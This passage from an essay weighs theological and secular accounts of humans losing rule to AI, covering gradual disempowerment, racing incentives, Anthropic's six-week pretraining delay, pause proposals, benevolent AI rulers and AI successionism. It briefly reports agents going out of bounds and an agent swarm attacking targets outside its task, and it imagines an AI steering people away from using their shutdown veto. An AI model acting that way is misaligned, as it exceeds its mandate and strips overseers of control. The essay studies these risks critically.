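Douglas would probably put the loss at year six, when the department stops deciding what justice requires for most claimants. *Epistemic Automation and the Deformation of the Human* (2026), a theological article, gives reasons to choose year three. When an algorithm arranges the information beforehand, the official judges the machine's answer instead of the claimant's situation, and people lose skills they stop using. Someone who cares only whether the department could reverse the change might put the loss later, when the last experienced caseworkers leave.

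Kulveit and colleagues would say the decisive loss happened outside the benefits office. Suppose that in year eleven the government halves the payments. Under the old system, caseworkers might have gone on strike or leaked the plan, and ministers would have worried about angry taxpayers. If the government now gets its revenue and labour from AI, it can ignore both groups. People lost the power to resist over many years, as the government stopped depending on their taxes and work, and the benefits office is only where the result becomes visible.

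The example also raises a difficulty for their argument, because many disability claimants do no paid work today and states support them anyway. A need for people's labour therefore cannot fully explain why states serve people. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that claimants benefit from protections that workers and voters won for everyone. But voters' consciences, and their fear of becoming disabled themselves, must also be part of the explanation, and AI would not necessarily remove either.

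A signature on a form does not show who is in control. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. Caseworkers may no longer control individual decisions, while parliament can still change the rules for benefits and have the department carry them out. According to The Week's *Vatican issues landmark AI Encyclical* (2026), Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI insists that people must be able to contest algorithms that influence public life. In year ten, a claimant could file an appeal, but it would mean little if the person hearing it had only four minutes and had never decided a claim.

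Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that people can still stop such a system. From the mid-2010s, the government used a simple automated calculation, with no advanced AI, to demand repayments from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. Many of them fought back, and in 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt it had calculated this way was not valid. It later repaid the money. Jedlička finds this kind of resistance missing from the gradual scenarios. In Australia, though, it took several years and needed human lawyers and judges.

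### Who could have refused?

The elders in 1 Samuel 8 asked for a king and could have decided against one, whereas gradual disempowerment involves no comparable decision. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintended result of many agents' actions, with no single defining event.

People can reach a result that none of them wants. Suppose two rival companies each earn 10 if both keep human oversight. If only one drops it, that company earns 14 and the other earns 4. If both drop it, each earns 7. Each company does better by dropping oversight whatever its rival does, so both drop it and earn 7 instead of 10. Neither chose that outcome, and it seems unfair to accuse a manager of abdication if holding out would have bankrupted the company.

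But the biblical story also includes competition. In 1 Samuel 12, Samuel recalls that the people demanded a king when they saw Nahash, king of the Ammonites, advancing against them. They were under military pressure from a rival with a centralised command, yet Samuel still calls the request wicked. Pressure may lessen the blame, but in this case the people still had a choice.

Gradual disempowerment also contains many smaller choices. Jedlička takes up an image of technology as an open door, in which people choose once when they invent something and again when they adopt it. The benefits department had no rival competing for its claimants, so it could have kept its caseworkers and accepted slower service and higher costs. The abdication reading therefore fits the department well. It fits poorly for an army facing an enemy with faster weapons, because the army would have much less freedom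 to choose.

Jones (2025), in *God, Humanity and AI*, an article on the website of a Seventh-day Adventist regional office, moves between the two accounts. He expects people to keep gradually ceding control to machines, which sounds like abdication, but he also accuses the heads of AI companies of accepting the risks "on our behalf". If that is right, most of humanity is not abdicating, because a few people are giving up control for everyone else.

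Blaming people for omissions narrows the gap between abdication and gradual disempowerment. *Image and Artifact*, a Christian statement on AI, denies that an impersonal technological inevitability rules history, and holds makers and users accountable for consequences they "foresee or ought to foresee". By that standard, a minister who approves every small step can be at fault for where the steps lead, particularly after researchers have published warnings. Ezekiel 33 similarly blames a watchman who sees an army coming and fails to blow the trumpet. He did not bring the army, but warning the city was his job. This reasoning applies to ministers, regulators and company heads, but hardly to a caseworker whom the department would have replaced within a week for refusing to go along.

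Collective responsibility covers more cases. The philosopher Virginia Held (1970), in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?*, argued that a group of strangers can be to blame for failing to organise if any reasonable person could see that they needed to act together. The two companies could have asked for a law that bound them both. Pope John Paul II (1987), in *Sollicitudo Rei Socialis*, traced "structures of sin" to the acts of individuals who build them and make them hard to remove. On both accounts, people can be at fault for a harmful system that nobody planned, but only if somebody could have acted differently.

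In the debate over Kulveit and colleagues' argument, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that coordination should be fairly easy because so few companies and states lead in AI. If that is right, gradual disempowerment is less likely, but if it happened anyway it would be much closer to abdication, because those companies and states could have stopped it. If coordination is nearly impossible, gradual disempowerment is more likely, but they would be less to blame for it.

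Some duties may remain even where nobody is to blame. In Deuteronomy 21, when people find a murder victim in open country and cannot identify the killer, the elders of the nearest town must declare that they did not shed the blood and perform a rite to remove the guilt from Israel. A generation that inherited an automated state could likewise be responsible for putting right a wrong it did not commit.

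### Can people give their rule away?

The abdication reading depends on the claim that humans have no right to transfer what they hold in trust. John Locke used a similar argument in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). He argued that people are God's workmanship and therefore God's property, so they do not own their lives outright. Because nobody can give away more power than he has, a person cannot give somebody else absolute power over his life, even by consent, and a contract of slavery is void. Locke accepted the enslavement of captives taken in a just war, so his argument rules out only slavery by agreement.

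Locke applied the same principle to government, arguing that a legislature may not pass its power to make laws to anyone else, because that power comes from the people. He also argued, against the royalist Robert Filmer, that Genesis 1:28 gave dominion over the animals to humankind in common. Filmer had claimed it for Adam and the kings who came after him. Together, these arguments suggest that no company, parliament or generation could sign dominion over to AI, because none of them owns it.

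Locke thought people could take paid service and set up governments, as long as they did not submit to absolute, arbitrary power. His reasoning rules out an irrevocable handover, but it would allow the benefits department to use AI that parliament could overrule and dismiss. Trusts in ordinary law often work this way. English trustees, for example, may hire an investment manager but must keep the arrangement under review. A theologian who wants to forbid revocable handovers as well needs a further reason, such as Douglas's claim that some decisions belong only to people.

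Secular philosophers have reached similar conclusions without claiming that people belong to God. Jean-Jacques Rousseau (1762), in *The Social Contract*, argued that a people can appoint officials to carry out its will but dissolves itself if it simply promises to obey. He added that even if parents could give away their own freedom, they could not give away their children's. John Stuart Mill (1859), in *On Liberty*, held that selling oneself into slavery defeats the purpose of letting people choose freely. Robert Nozick (1974) disagreed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where he thought a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery.

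Rousseau's point about children is the most useful, because it would hold even if Nozick were right about adults. Permanent disempowerment would bind people not yet born, who had agreed to nothing. This is a strong secular argument against an irreversible handover. But if every generation could end AI rule and freely chose to continue it, the secular objection would lose much of its force. The theological objection would remain, because human consent cannot release people from a duty they owe to God. However, it depends on God having forbidden the transfer, which Genesis does not say directly.

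Neither kind of argument prevents the loss. When Locke says people "cannot" enslave themselves, he means they have no right to, while Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could become powerless whatever their rights. If a handover to AI is void, humans always have the right to take their rule back. To use that right, the department in the example would need to keep training some caseworkers and let them decide enough real claims to stay good at it, even when the AI does the job better.

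## Overreach compared with the race to build advanced AI

On the overreach reading, the fault lies in the ambition of the people who build advanced AI, and humans lose their rule as a consequence. The fault comes before anyone seizes power or gives it away, so a company could be guilty of overreach while its systems still obeyed it, and even if the project failed.

The biblical models treat the loss as a punishment. At Babel, God scatters the builders. In Genesis 3, Adam and Eve eat the forbidden fruit after the serpent promises that it will make them like gods. God then curses the ground, which grows thorns and feeds them only through hard labour, so reaching for more weakens their command of the earth. Warnings about AI don't need God to intervene, since the AI could do the damage itself. An atheist can agree that people who build what they cannot control are likely to lose control. The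 religious claim adds that they were wrong to try, because God had set the limit they crossed.

### Riedener's argument from pride

The philosopher Stefan Riedener turned this claim into an argument in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (2021). He asked how much Christians should care about preventing human extinction, and took his premises from Thomas Aquinas. He gave three reasons why self-inflicted extinction would be gravely wrong, one of which is that it would be an act of pride.

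1. A proud person aims at more than is proportionate to him, and God decides what is proportionate.
2. Deciding who lives and who dies is a power that God has kept for himself.
3. If a technology that humans could not control wiped them out, they would have overrated their mastery of it.
4. Their extinction would also amount to a decision about life and death on an astronomical scale.
5. Extinction of this kind would therefore be an enormous act of pride.

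Aquinas considered pride the worst of sins because a proud person resists God, while other sinners may act from ignorance or weakness. From the second premise he concluded that suicide is always wrong, though he allowed the death penalty. Riedener expects many Christians to reject those details, but he doubts that any plausible idea of humility could permit a technology that accidentally ended the species. To show the scale in the fourth premise, he imagines humanity surviving another billion years, with 10 billion people alive at any time and each living to 100. Extinction would then prevent 100 million billion lives.

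The third premise is the weakest. If engineers correctly estimate a one in a hundred chance of disaster and the disaster happens, that does not show that they overrated anything. In Luke 13, Jesus mentions eighteen people killed when a tower in Siloam fell, and denies that they were worse sinners than anyone else in Jerusalem. He was talking about the victims, but inferring the builders' guilt from a collapse is just as risky.

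Riedener has a better argument when he considers whether good intentions excuse an accident. Aquinas held that someone who kills unintentionally, but without taking "due care", is in a sense guilty of homicide. He also introduced the doctrine of double effect, on which people may sometimes cause a harm they foresee but do not intend. As Riedener reads him, whether they may do so depends on how good the intended result is, how bad the harm is, and whether there was a safer way to get the same good. Riedener compares developers to a driver who speeds over a crossing to reach a faculty meeting on time, and who is at fault for the risk even if nobody gets hurt. By this argument, people who build dangerous AI carelessly could already be guilty.

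Riedener limits his argument to cases where humans die out through their own actions before another intelligence replaces them. He leaves open whether people would be guilty of pride if they turned themselves into AI and left humankind behind. An AI that took over but kept everyone alive would also fall outside his argument, because nobody would have made a decision about life and death. To cover this case, a theologian could replace the second premise with the claim that God alone appoints the rulers of the earth. Genesis 1 supports that claim fairly well, since God grants dominion there without consulting anyone.

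He condemns taking a large risk with everyone's lives when a safer course would bring nearly the same benefits. This leaves room for ambitious engineering, since he thinks it would also be pride to assume that no asteroid could wipe humans out, and defending against asteroids takes advanced technology.

### Babel and Jerusalem in *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV made Babel a central image in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical, or formal papal letter, on AI. The Vatican published the letter on 25 May 2026. It is dated 15 May, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial workers.

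In sections 7 to 10, Leo contrasts Babel with the rebuilding of Jerusalem. For him, Babel stands for uniformity, control from the top and the hope of escaping human limits through technical skill alone. In the fifth century BC, Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court, got the king's permission to repair Jerusalem's ruined walls. The Book of Nehemiah lists the priests, goldsmiths and families who each repaired a stretch. In *Pope Leo’s First AI Encyclical*, a sympathetic commentary, Levin explains that Leo also gives everyone today a section of the wall, including researchers, entrepreneurs, workers and legislators.

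People are building in both stories, so Leo is objecting to how the builders of Babel work and what they want. Riedener sees overreach as something humanity does as a whole, whereas Leo worries about a few people seeking power over everyone else.

Genesis gives Leo only partial support. It mentions no tyrant and no forced labour, and God's stated worry is that nothing the people plan will be beyond them. The first-century Jewish historian Josephus put a tyrant called Nimrod in charge of the tower. Nehemiah is also an awkward hero, because he tells the leaders of neighbouring peoples that they have no share in Jerusalem and later beats men who have married foreign women. Chopra-McGowan (2026), in *What ‘Magnifica Humanitas’ misunderstood about The Tower of Babel, Nehemiah and A.I*, objects that Leo treats the two stories as moral opposites, while the biblical traditions "resist such neat binaries".

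Babel is also an odd match for a race, because its builders have no competitors. Everyone speaks one language and works on one tower, and nations can become rivals only after God scatters them. In section 200, Leo calls for an international framework to curb the technological arms race, which would need some of the cooperation that the builders of Babel had. Theologians have long read the story of Pentecost in Acts 2, where visitors from many countries each hear the apostles speaking in their own language, as the undoing of Babel. The nations remain different but can understand one another, which is roughly what a treaty on AI would require.

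Leo's practical advice deals with abdication as well as overreach. He says human intelligence should guide artificial intelligence (section 97). He warns against handing judgement to algorithms, which can make a decision look neutral when nobody has taken responsibility for it (section 103). He also asks for careful evaluation, sometimes slower adoption of AI, and a politics that does not abdicate (section 106). According to Wysocki's *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’* (2026), Leo had been talking about a pause long before it became a public controversy in September 2026.

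In section 107, Leo discusses alignment, which means getting AI systems to act on the goals and values people intend. He argues that more moral AI is "not enough if that morality is determined by a few", because those few would build their own moral vision into systems everyone depends on. He wants open debate about those values, and politics that can slow things down. In section 110 he calls for AI to be "disarmed", meaning an end to the arms-race mentality in business as well as in war.

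Together, these sections fault a few builders for reaching too far and the officials who could restrain them for not doing so. Correcting the second failure would help correct the first, since officials who did their job would limit what the builders could attempt.

### The missing superintelligence

Leo never mentions superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. *What the Pope got wrong* (2026), a commentary in Transformer, a publication about AI, compares the encyclical, with its attention to biased algorithms, water use and control of data, to an AI ethics paper from 2022. It also points out that retraining, which Leo recommends for displaced workers, would do little if AI companies automated jobs on the scale they hope for. It concludes that Leo calls for a new spiritual, ethical and political framework for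 technologies like AI but does not supply one.

The Vatican had addressed both AGI and catastrophic risk sixteen months earlier in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two of its departments issued in January 2025. The note raised the danger to humanity's survival in its discussion of autonomous weapons. An encyclical carries more authority than a departmental note, so the silence in *Magnifica Humanitas* looked like a step back. Levin, who admires *Magnifica Humanitas*, thinks the Church will soon need another encyclical to deal with these questions.

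In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, tries to explain the omission. He praises section 107, and also section 98, where Leo says that developers grow AI systems more than they design them and do not know how the systems work inside. But in section 99 Leo says that AI only imitates some functions of human intelligence and does not understand what it produces. Häggström suspects that this view made it easy for Leo to assume that AI could never challenge humanity's position.

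If Leo did assume that, he was mistaken, because a system can plan better than people without understanding anything in his sense. But section 99 does not commit him to the assumption, and he grants there that AI often surpasses human intelligence in speed and computing capacity. He may have wanted to avoid predictions, since popes write encyclicals to last and he warns in section 98 that statements about AI risks quickly go out of date. That would be a good reason to leave out forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive, but a poor reason to leave out any principle about machines that people might be unable to stop.

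Leo's defenders can reply that he did address loss of control, by addressing its causes. A company that expects a rival to release a model first has less time to test its own. Governments that see AI as a weapon are reluctant to tell each other about failures. When a handful of firms make the decisions, few people are in a position to object. "Disarming" AI in Leo's sense would ease all these problems. Levin calls the passage direct support for international work on AGI safety, and even Transformer credits Leo for criticising the race.

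This is a good reply, and it makes the encyclical more relevant to AI takeover than its vocabulary suggests. But ending the race would only give developers more time to solve the technical problems.

### A tower with nothing wrong with it

The builders in Genesis 11 do sound work. They bake their bricks thoroughly, use bitumen for mortar, and make progress until God stops them. The story raises questions about what the builders want and who is in charge, but gives readers no reason to doubt the quality of the construction.

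An AI system may be faulty even when its builders mean well. AISI had good intentions, but its agents still went out of bounds in July 2026. Even if Leo got everything he asked for, including open debate about values, no arms race and a project that belonged to everyone, engineers would still be training a system whose inner workings they did not understand. They could fail to instil the values that people had agreed on democratically.

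Motives and ownership still matter, because they affect how hard anyone looks for such faults and whether they act on what they find. But it is a mistake to treat good motives as evidence that a system is safe. The Babel story encourages that mistake, and comparing it with Nehemiah's does not correct it, because Nehemiah has good motives and his wall also stands.

A law in Deuteronomy 22 would usefully complement both stories. Anyone who builds a house, whatever their reasons for wanting it, must put a parapet around the roof or be guilty if somebody falls off. The law requires much the same as Aquinas's due care, and a regulator could easily turn it into a rule about testing AI systems before use.

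### How careful people end up racing

The secular explanation of racing doesn't require anyone to be proud. In the earlier example of two companies that both dropped human oversight, each was protecting its earnings. A developer may also race out of an unselfish fear that somebody less careful will build advanced AI first.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley puts numbers on this fear. Suppose a company thinks the chance of a good outcome is 80% if it builds powerful AI first and 60% if a rival does. Stopping while the rival carries on would lower that chance by 20 percentage points, so Dearnaley concludes that stopping alone is a bad bet.

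His comparison leaves out the possibility that the rival would stop too. Suppose things have a 95% chance of going well if both stop until they have solved the safety problems, and the rival has a chance *p* of following. Stopping then gives an overall chance of 0.95*p* + 0.60(1 − *p*), which is more than 0.80 only if *p* is above about 57%. A company that thinks its rival probably wouldn't follow will keep building, though its leaders may sincerely wish they could stop.

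Pride can still lead the company to overestimate its chance of success. If the real chance is 70%, stopping becomes the better choice when *p* is above about 29%. The rival can do the same calculation in its own favour. Each may believe that it is the more careful of the two, but they cannot both be right. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, criticises the argument that powerful AI is dangerous, "we are the good guys", and so we should hurry to build it first. He finds it among both nationalistic technology entrepreneurs and thoughtful people who worry about safety, and argues that the two groups end up with basically the same plan.

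But companies can also race when their estimates are honest. If the rival really is less careful, the company with the 80% chance is not overrating itself, and urging it to be humble would not change its calculation. A critic using the overreach reading can then accuse the rival of pride, but the careful company keeps adding to the same danger.

Unlike the builders of Babel, many of the people building advanced AI say they want help to slow down. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a deliberate pace.

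### Anthropic's six-week delay

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In September, he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. His plan starts with placing outside evaluators in each company. It also calls for common limits among companies in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments.

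In a sequel published on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and he does not want to lose its benefits. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had nevertheless delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called it "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

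The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The gain is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei suggests that a law should require 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence. They explain that the delay would be short because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

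| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of at least six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait after every new leading model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research (Lifland); 126 days to superintelligence with a 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) |

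In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but none of these measures would add close to that much time. Although the figures come from one uncertain model, they would have to be badly wrong to change that conclusion. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50 km/h, but he revised that to 85 after the November essay.

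The delay may still have some value. Better security could prevent the theft of a dangerous model, and a leading company has shown it can voluntarily give up some time. Lifland sees the 14-day wait as useful practice for longer ones. But one commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs.

### What humility asks of one company

Riedener asks what humanity as a whole ought to do, not what any one person should do. If humanity acted as a single agent, his argument would imply that it should slow down, and it would be able to. A company can slow only itself, so it has to decide whether to stop while others continue.

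Häggström thinks it should. He holds that anyone on track to destroy the world must take any chance to delay or avoid that outcome, whatever competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, similarly argues that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to carry on. This position is called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness".

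The blogger Scott Alexander opposes relying on SURA. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most committed to alignment. According to Buterin, Alexander also wants to keep open a third plan, in which those companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of the others as they can and use the lead to make it safer.

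Aquinas gives Häggström's side some support. He held that some actions are evil whatever their result, so on Riedener's account a Christian may not murder a scientist even to reduce the risk of extinction. If building dangerous AI without due care is wrong in the same way, a company cannot excuse it by pointing to a rival who would do worse. In 2 Samuel 6, the oxen pulling the ark of God stumble, Uzzah puts out his hand to steady it, and God strikes him dead for touching it. David is angry, as many readers have been, but the story strongly suggests that wanting to prevent an accident does not give someone the right to take hold.

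Still, building AI is more like Riedener's speeding car than like murder, because the wrong depends on the size of the risk and on the alternatives. Amodei's strongest defence is that there is no alternative, because stopping would give the lead to someone worse. Irving (2026) proposes an alternative in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. A leading company would stop its work on more capable models, move those researchers to alignment and products, and resume if others did not pause in response. The company would then find out whether its rivals would follow, instead of guessing at *p* in the earlier calculation. Irving admits that companies rarely act on evidence as ambiguous as a rival's reaction, and the company would lose some of its lead. But unless that loss is very large, it is hard to argue that carrying on is necessary. Lifland would go further by pausing as soon as possible,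 trying to negotiate a slowdown with China, and restarting slowly only if the talks failed.

Humility alone does not require a company to stop building advanced AI for good. A company can be proud in thinking that the world needs it to win, or that everyone will follow its example if it stops. But it should doubt its estimate of how much safer it is than its rivals, because it has good reason to want that estimate to be high.

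Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He wrote this less than two weeks after the company first sold shares to the public, when stopping would have been extremely expensive for the people deciding. Outside evaluators can check Anthropic's safety practices and report what they find. Amodei also wants governments to be able to block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Unless governments have that power, a company that overestimates its ability to build AI safely can keep building for as long as it believes its estimate.

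## What would be lost if humans no longer ruled

An AI that nobody can control might kill everyone, or it might leave people alive, comfortable and powerless. Humans would stop ruling in both cases, but they would lose far more in the first, and according to some accounts of ethics there is nothing wrong with the second. Theological and secular writers disagree in large part because they have different losses in mind.

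### Lives, welfare, potential, self-government and office

Lives are lost when people die who would otherwise have gone on living. Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Utilitarians, who hold the best-known welfare-based theory of ethics, compare outcomes by their total welfare, regardless of who has it.

Long-term potential is the range of good futures that are still possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk covers the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. It doesn't mention humans. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but he counts any new moral agents that humans create as part of humanity. On either definition, the potential could survive even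 if humans did not.

Philosophers disagree about how much potential there is to lose. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad argues that if the risk is that high, the future is worth less, because humanity probably won't last long. In his simplest model, each century has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*, so the expected value of all later centuries is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries like this one; at 0.1%, it is worth 999. The future is worth much more if the danger will soon pass, but Thorstad doubts that anyone has good evidence that it will.

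Self-government is people's shared power to choose their society's goals and to challenge and remove whoever governs them. Chin and colleagues treat choosing goals as just as important as achieving them. They describe three ways a group may lose the ability to set goals: it may be unable to set any, for instance because it no longer exists; it may lose the ability in one area of life; or it may be stuck with goals it can no longer change.

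Republican political philosophers (unrelated to the American party) understand freedom as non-domination. On Philip Pettit's definition, one agent dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning without having to answer to the other's interests or opinions. A slave with a kind master is therefore unfree even when the master leaves him alone. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that the more familiar ideas of freedom, as the absence of interference or as rational self-control, do not account for this kind of unfreedom.

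On the theological account, dominion is an office, meaning a task that God assigns to humans together with the authority to carry it out and a duty to answer for the result. Humans could hold this office without exercising it, and they would lose it altogether only if God withdrew it or no humans were left.

### Four ways to stop ruling

The table applies these definitions to four cases. In the first, an accident with AI kills everyone, and the AI doesn't last either. In the second, an AI that nobody can remove governs well, and people live comfortably. In the third, there is no violence, but people have fewer and fewer children until the last humans die of old age, and artificial minds wiser than ours carry on. In the fourth, a few people use AI to rule everyone else.

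| Case | Lives | Welfare | Long-term potential | Self-government | Office under God |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Nobody left to hold it |
| Benevolent AI ruler | Kept | Kept, perhaps improved | Disputed | Lost | Held but not exercised |
| Wiser successors | None cut short | Perhaps more in total, but none of it human | Kept, as Bostrom and Ord define it | Ends with humanity | Nobody left to hold it |
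| A few people ruling through AI | Mostly kept | Depends on the rulers | Lost if their rule is bad and permanent | Lost for nearly everyone | Exercised only by a few |

Every account condemns the extinction case, so it does little to distinguish them. But besides his argument from pride, Riedener gives two reasons to condemn it that do not depend on adding up welfare.

One loss is that humanity would fail to fulfill its natural purpose. Aquinas believed that people could learn something of God's plan from the inclinations God gave them, which include staying alive, having and raising children, and seeking the truth about God. Individuals may remain celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. If it drove itself extinct, it would fail collectively, irreversibly, and in every respect, because people must exist to do anything else well. Riedener acknowledges that Christians have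 not always agreed. Saint Paul seems to have thought it would be best if everyone were celibate, and the Cathars, a medieval sect, considered reproduction evil.

Aquinas's other reason, on Riedener's reading, is that human extinction would destroy the most valuable part of the physical world. For Aquinas, humans are made in God's image because they are the only bodily creatures that can know God. A world of flourishing societies therefore differs in kind from a world with one lizard enjoying the sun, whereas a utilitarian sees only a difference of degree.

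Neither reason depends on how long humanity could expect to survive, so Thorstad's calculation doesn't weaken them much. Riedener also thinks that atheists could accept versions of both, since they can hold that humanity has a role to fulfil or a special value.

### Ruled well

A better test is a benevolent AI ruler that ends wars, cures most diseases and lets people live more or less as they like. Chin and colleagues summarise the philosopher Adam Bales's distinction between three forms of disempowerment. AI might dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their power to get what is worth having, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. The benevolent ruler does not incapacitate people, who can still choose careers and plan holidays. It does dominate and disenfranchise them, and they cannot choose a different government.

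If people's lives go better under AI rule than before, a utilitarian has no reason to object to it. Some other welfare theorists would object, because they count running one's own affairs as part of a good life, but they would still have to weigh that loss against benefits such as cured diseases. On the theological account, AI rule is objectionable however well people live, as was the rule of Athaliah, who seized the throne of Judah.

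Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, reaches the same conclusion without mentioning God. He starts from a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if we are lucky, the machines might keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He considers three ways the AI might avoid being a master. It might interfere only when that is good for people, but a benevolent dictator could do the same and would still be a master. It might consult people first and listen to their reasons, but citizens are free only if they can also check a government that fails to convince them, as a last resort by overthrowing it. Or its designers might guarantee that it never wanted to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this case is difficult for the theory, but he argues that people would still be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted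 to.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies Pettit's standard in the same way, and also raises a difficulty for democrats. The political scientist Robert Dahl rejected rule by wise guardians partly because no human guardian could know enough. A superintelligence might know enough. Democrats would then need a reason to reject its rule that does not depend on the ruler's ignorance, and non-domination gives them one.

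It also explains why good behaviour by an AI would not be enough. People might keep a legal right to switch off a ruling AI but never use it, either because they are satisfied or because the AI has arranged things so that they never think of using it. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), an AI that valued only human welfare would have no reason to prefer the first case to the second. To prefer the first, it would have to value people's informed control for its own sake.

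Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, shows that the theological and republican accounts are hard to combine. He replaces the AI in Sparrow's argument with God. God is benevolent, but he can interfere in people's choices, and they cannot overthrow him. If unchecked power is enough to make people unfree, and they should want to be free, they should want God not to exist.

A believer might answer that God listens. In Genesis 18, Abraham gets God to agree to spare the city of Sodom if it contains fifty good people, then bargains him down to forty-five and eventually ten. This meets half of Sparrow's condition, because God responds to reasons. But Abraham could have done nothing if God had refused.

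According to Sparrow's republican argument against AI, unchecked power is objectionable whoever holds it, so Christians who use the argument need to explain why it doesn't apply to God. Their best explanation is that God made the world and has a right to govern it, while an AI has no such right. This explanation departs from republicanism because it makes unchecked power objectionable only when the holder has no right to govern.

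Luck concludes that freedom is not the only thing that matters. He imagines humans growing so decadent that they decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxuries. An AI that could overrule them would be better than one that could not, even though it would dominate them. He adds that parents rightly dominate small children. These examples show that domination can be justified in an emergency, or over people who cannot yet look after themselves. They give much less support to permanent rule over adults who plan nothing so terrible, and Luck says he is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

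### Wiser successors

Some people would welcome the third case. Chin and colleagues describe a growing group of "AI successionists", who are willing to let artificial minds succeed humanity. Some of them explicitly oppose human suffering but don't think the future has to belong to our species.

One argument for this view is that digital minds could produce more total welfare than people. *Eigenism* (2026), which opposes the conclusion, explains that if digital minds were cheaper to run, quicker to copy and easier to keep happy, utilitarians would seemingly have to recommend replacing humanity. Suppose the resources that support one person with a welfare of 80 could run 100 digital minds with a welfare of 2 each. The switch would raise total welfare from 80 to 200, although each digital mind's life would be far worse than the person's. Many philosophers treat results like this as a reason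 not to add up welfare across lives.

A more attractive argument is that the successors might be wiser, kinder and more accomplished than we are. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found four speakers who argued that machines could carry life from Earth, and the human legacy, into space. On this view, the machines would succeed humanity as children succeed their parents.

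The secular objections are weaker here than they were against the benevolent ruler. If every couple freely decided not to have children, the AI would not have interfered with anyone, and nobody would be left for it to dominate once the last people had died. Chin and colleagues worry that an ideology could persuade humanity to give up setting its own goals, and they want any such change to come slowly enough for people to check that it benefits them. This caution is sensible because nobody could reverse the decision afterwards, but it is not a reason to refuse altogether.

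*Eigenism* also replies that welfare has moral weight only when it is connected to other people's, so new minds come to matter as they join a community, not simply because someone runs more copies. But it also claims that individuals carry the most weight when they bring something irreplaceable to the group. A lonely person with no special talent would then seem to count for less, and a defense of humanity should not require accepting that. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a simpler secular answer in his essay "The Human Prejudice", where he argued that people can reasonably take humanity's side because they are human, without proving that humanity matters more from a cosmic point of view.

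Riedener's argument from natural end implies that even a peaceful succession would be wrong, because the species would fail to preserve itself. But his conclusions do not cover succession by another intelligence. He closes by asking whether humans who turned themselves into AI would fail to reach their natural end or fulfil it through their ingenuity, and whether the cosmos would lose its most valuable part or gain from "a more perfect form of reason".

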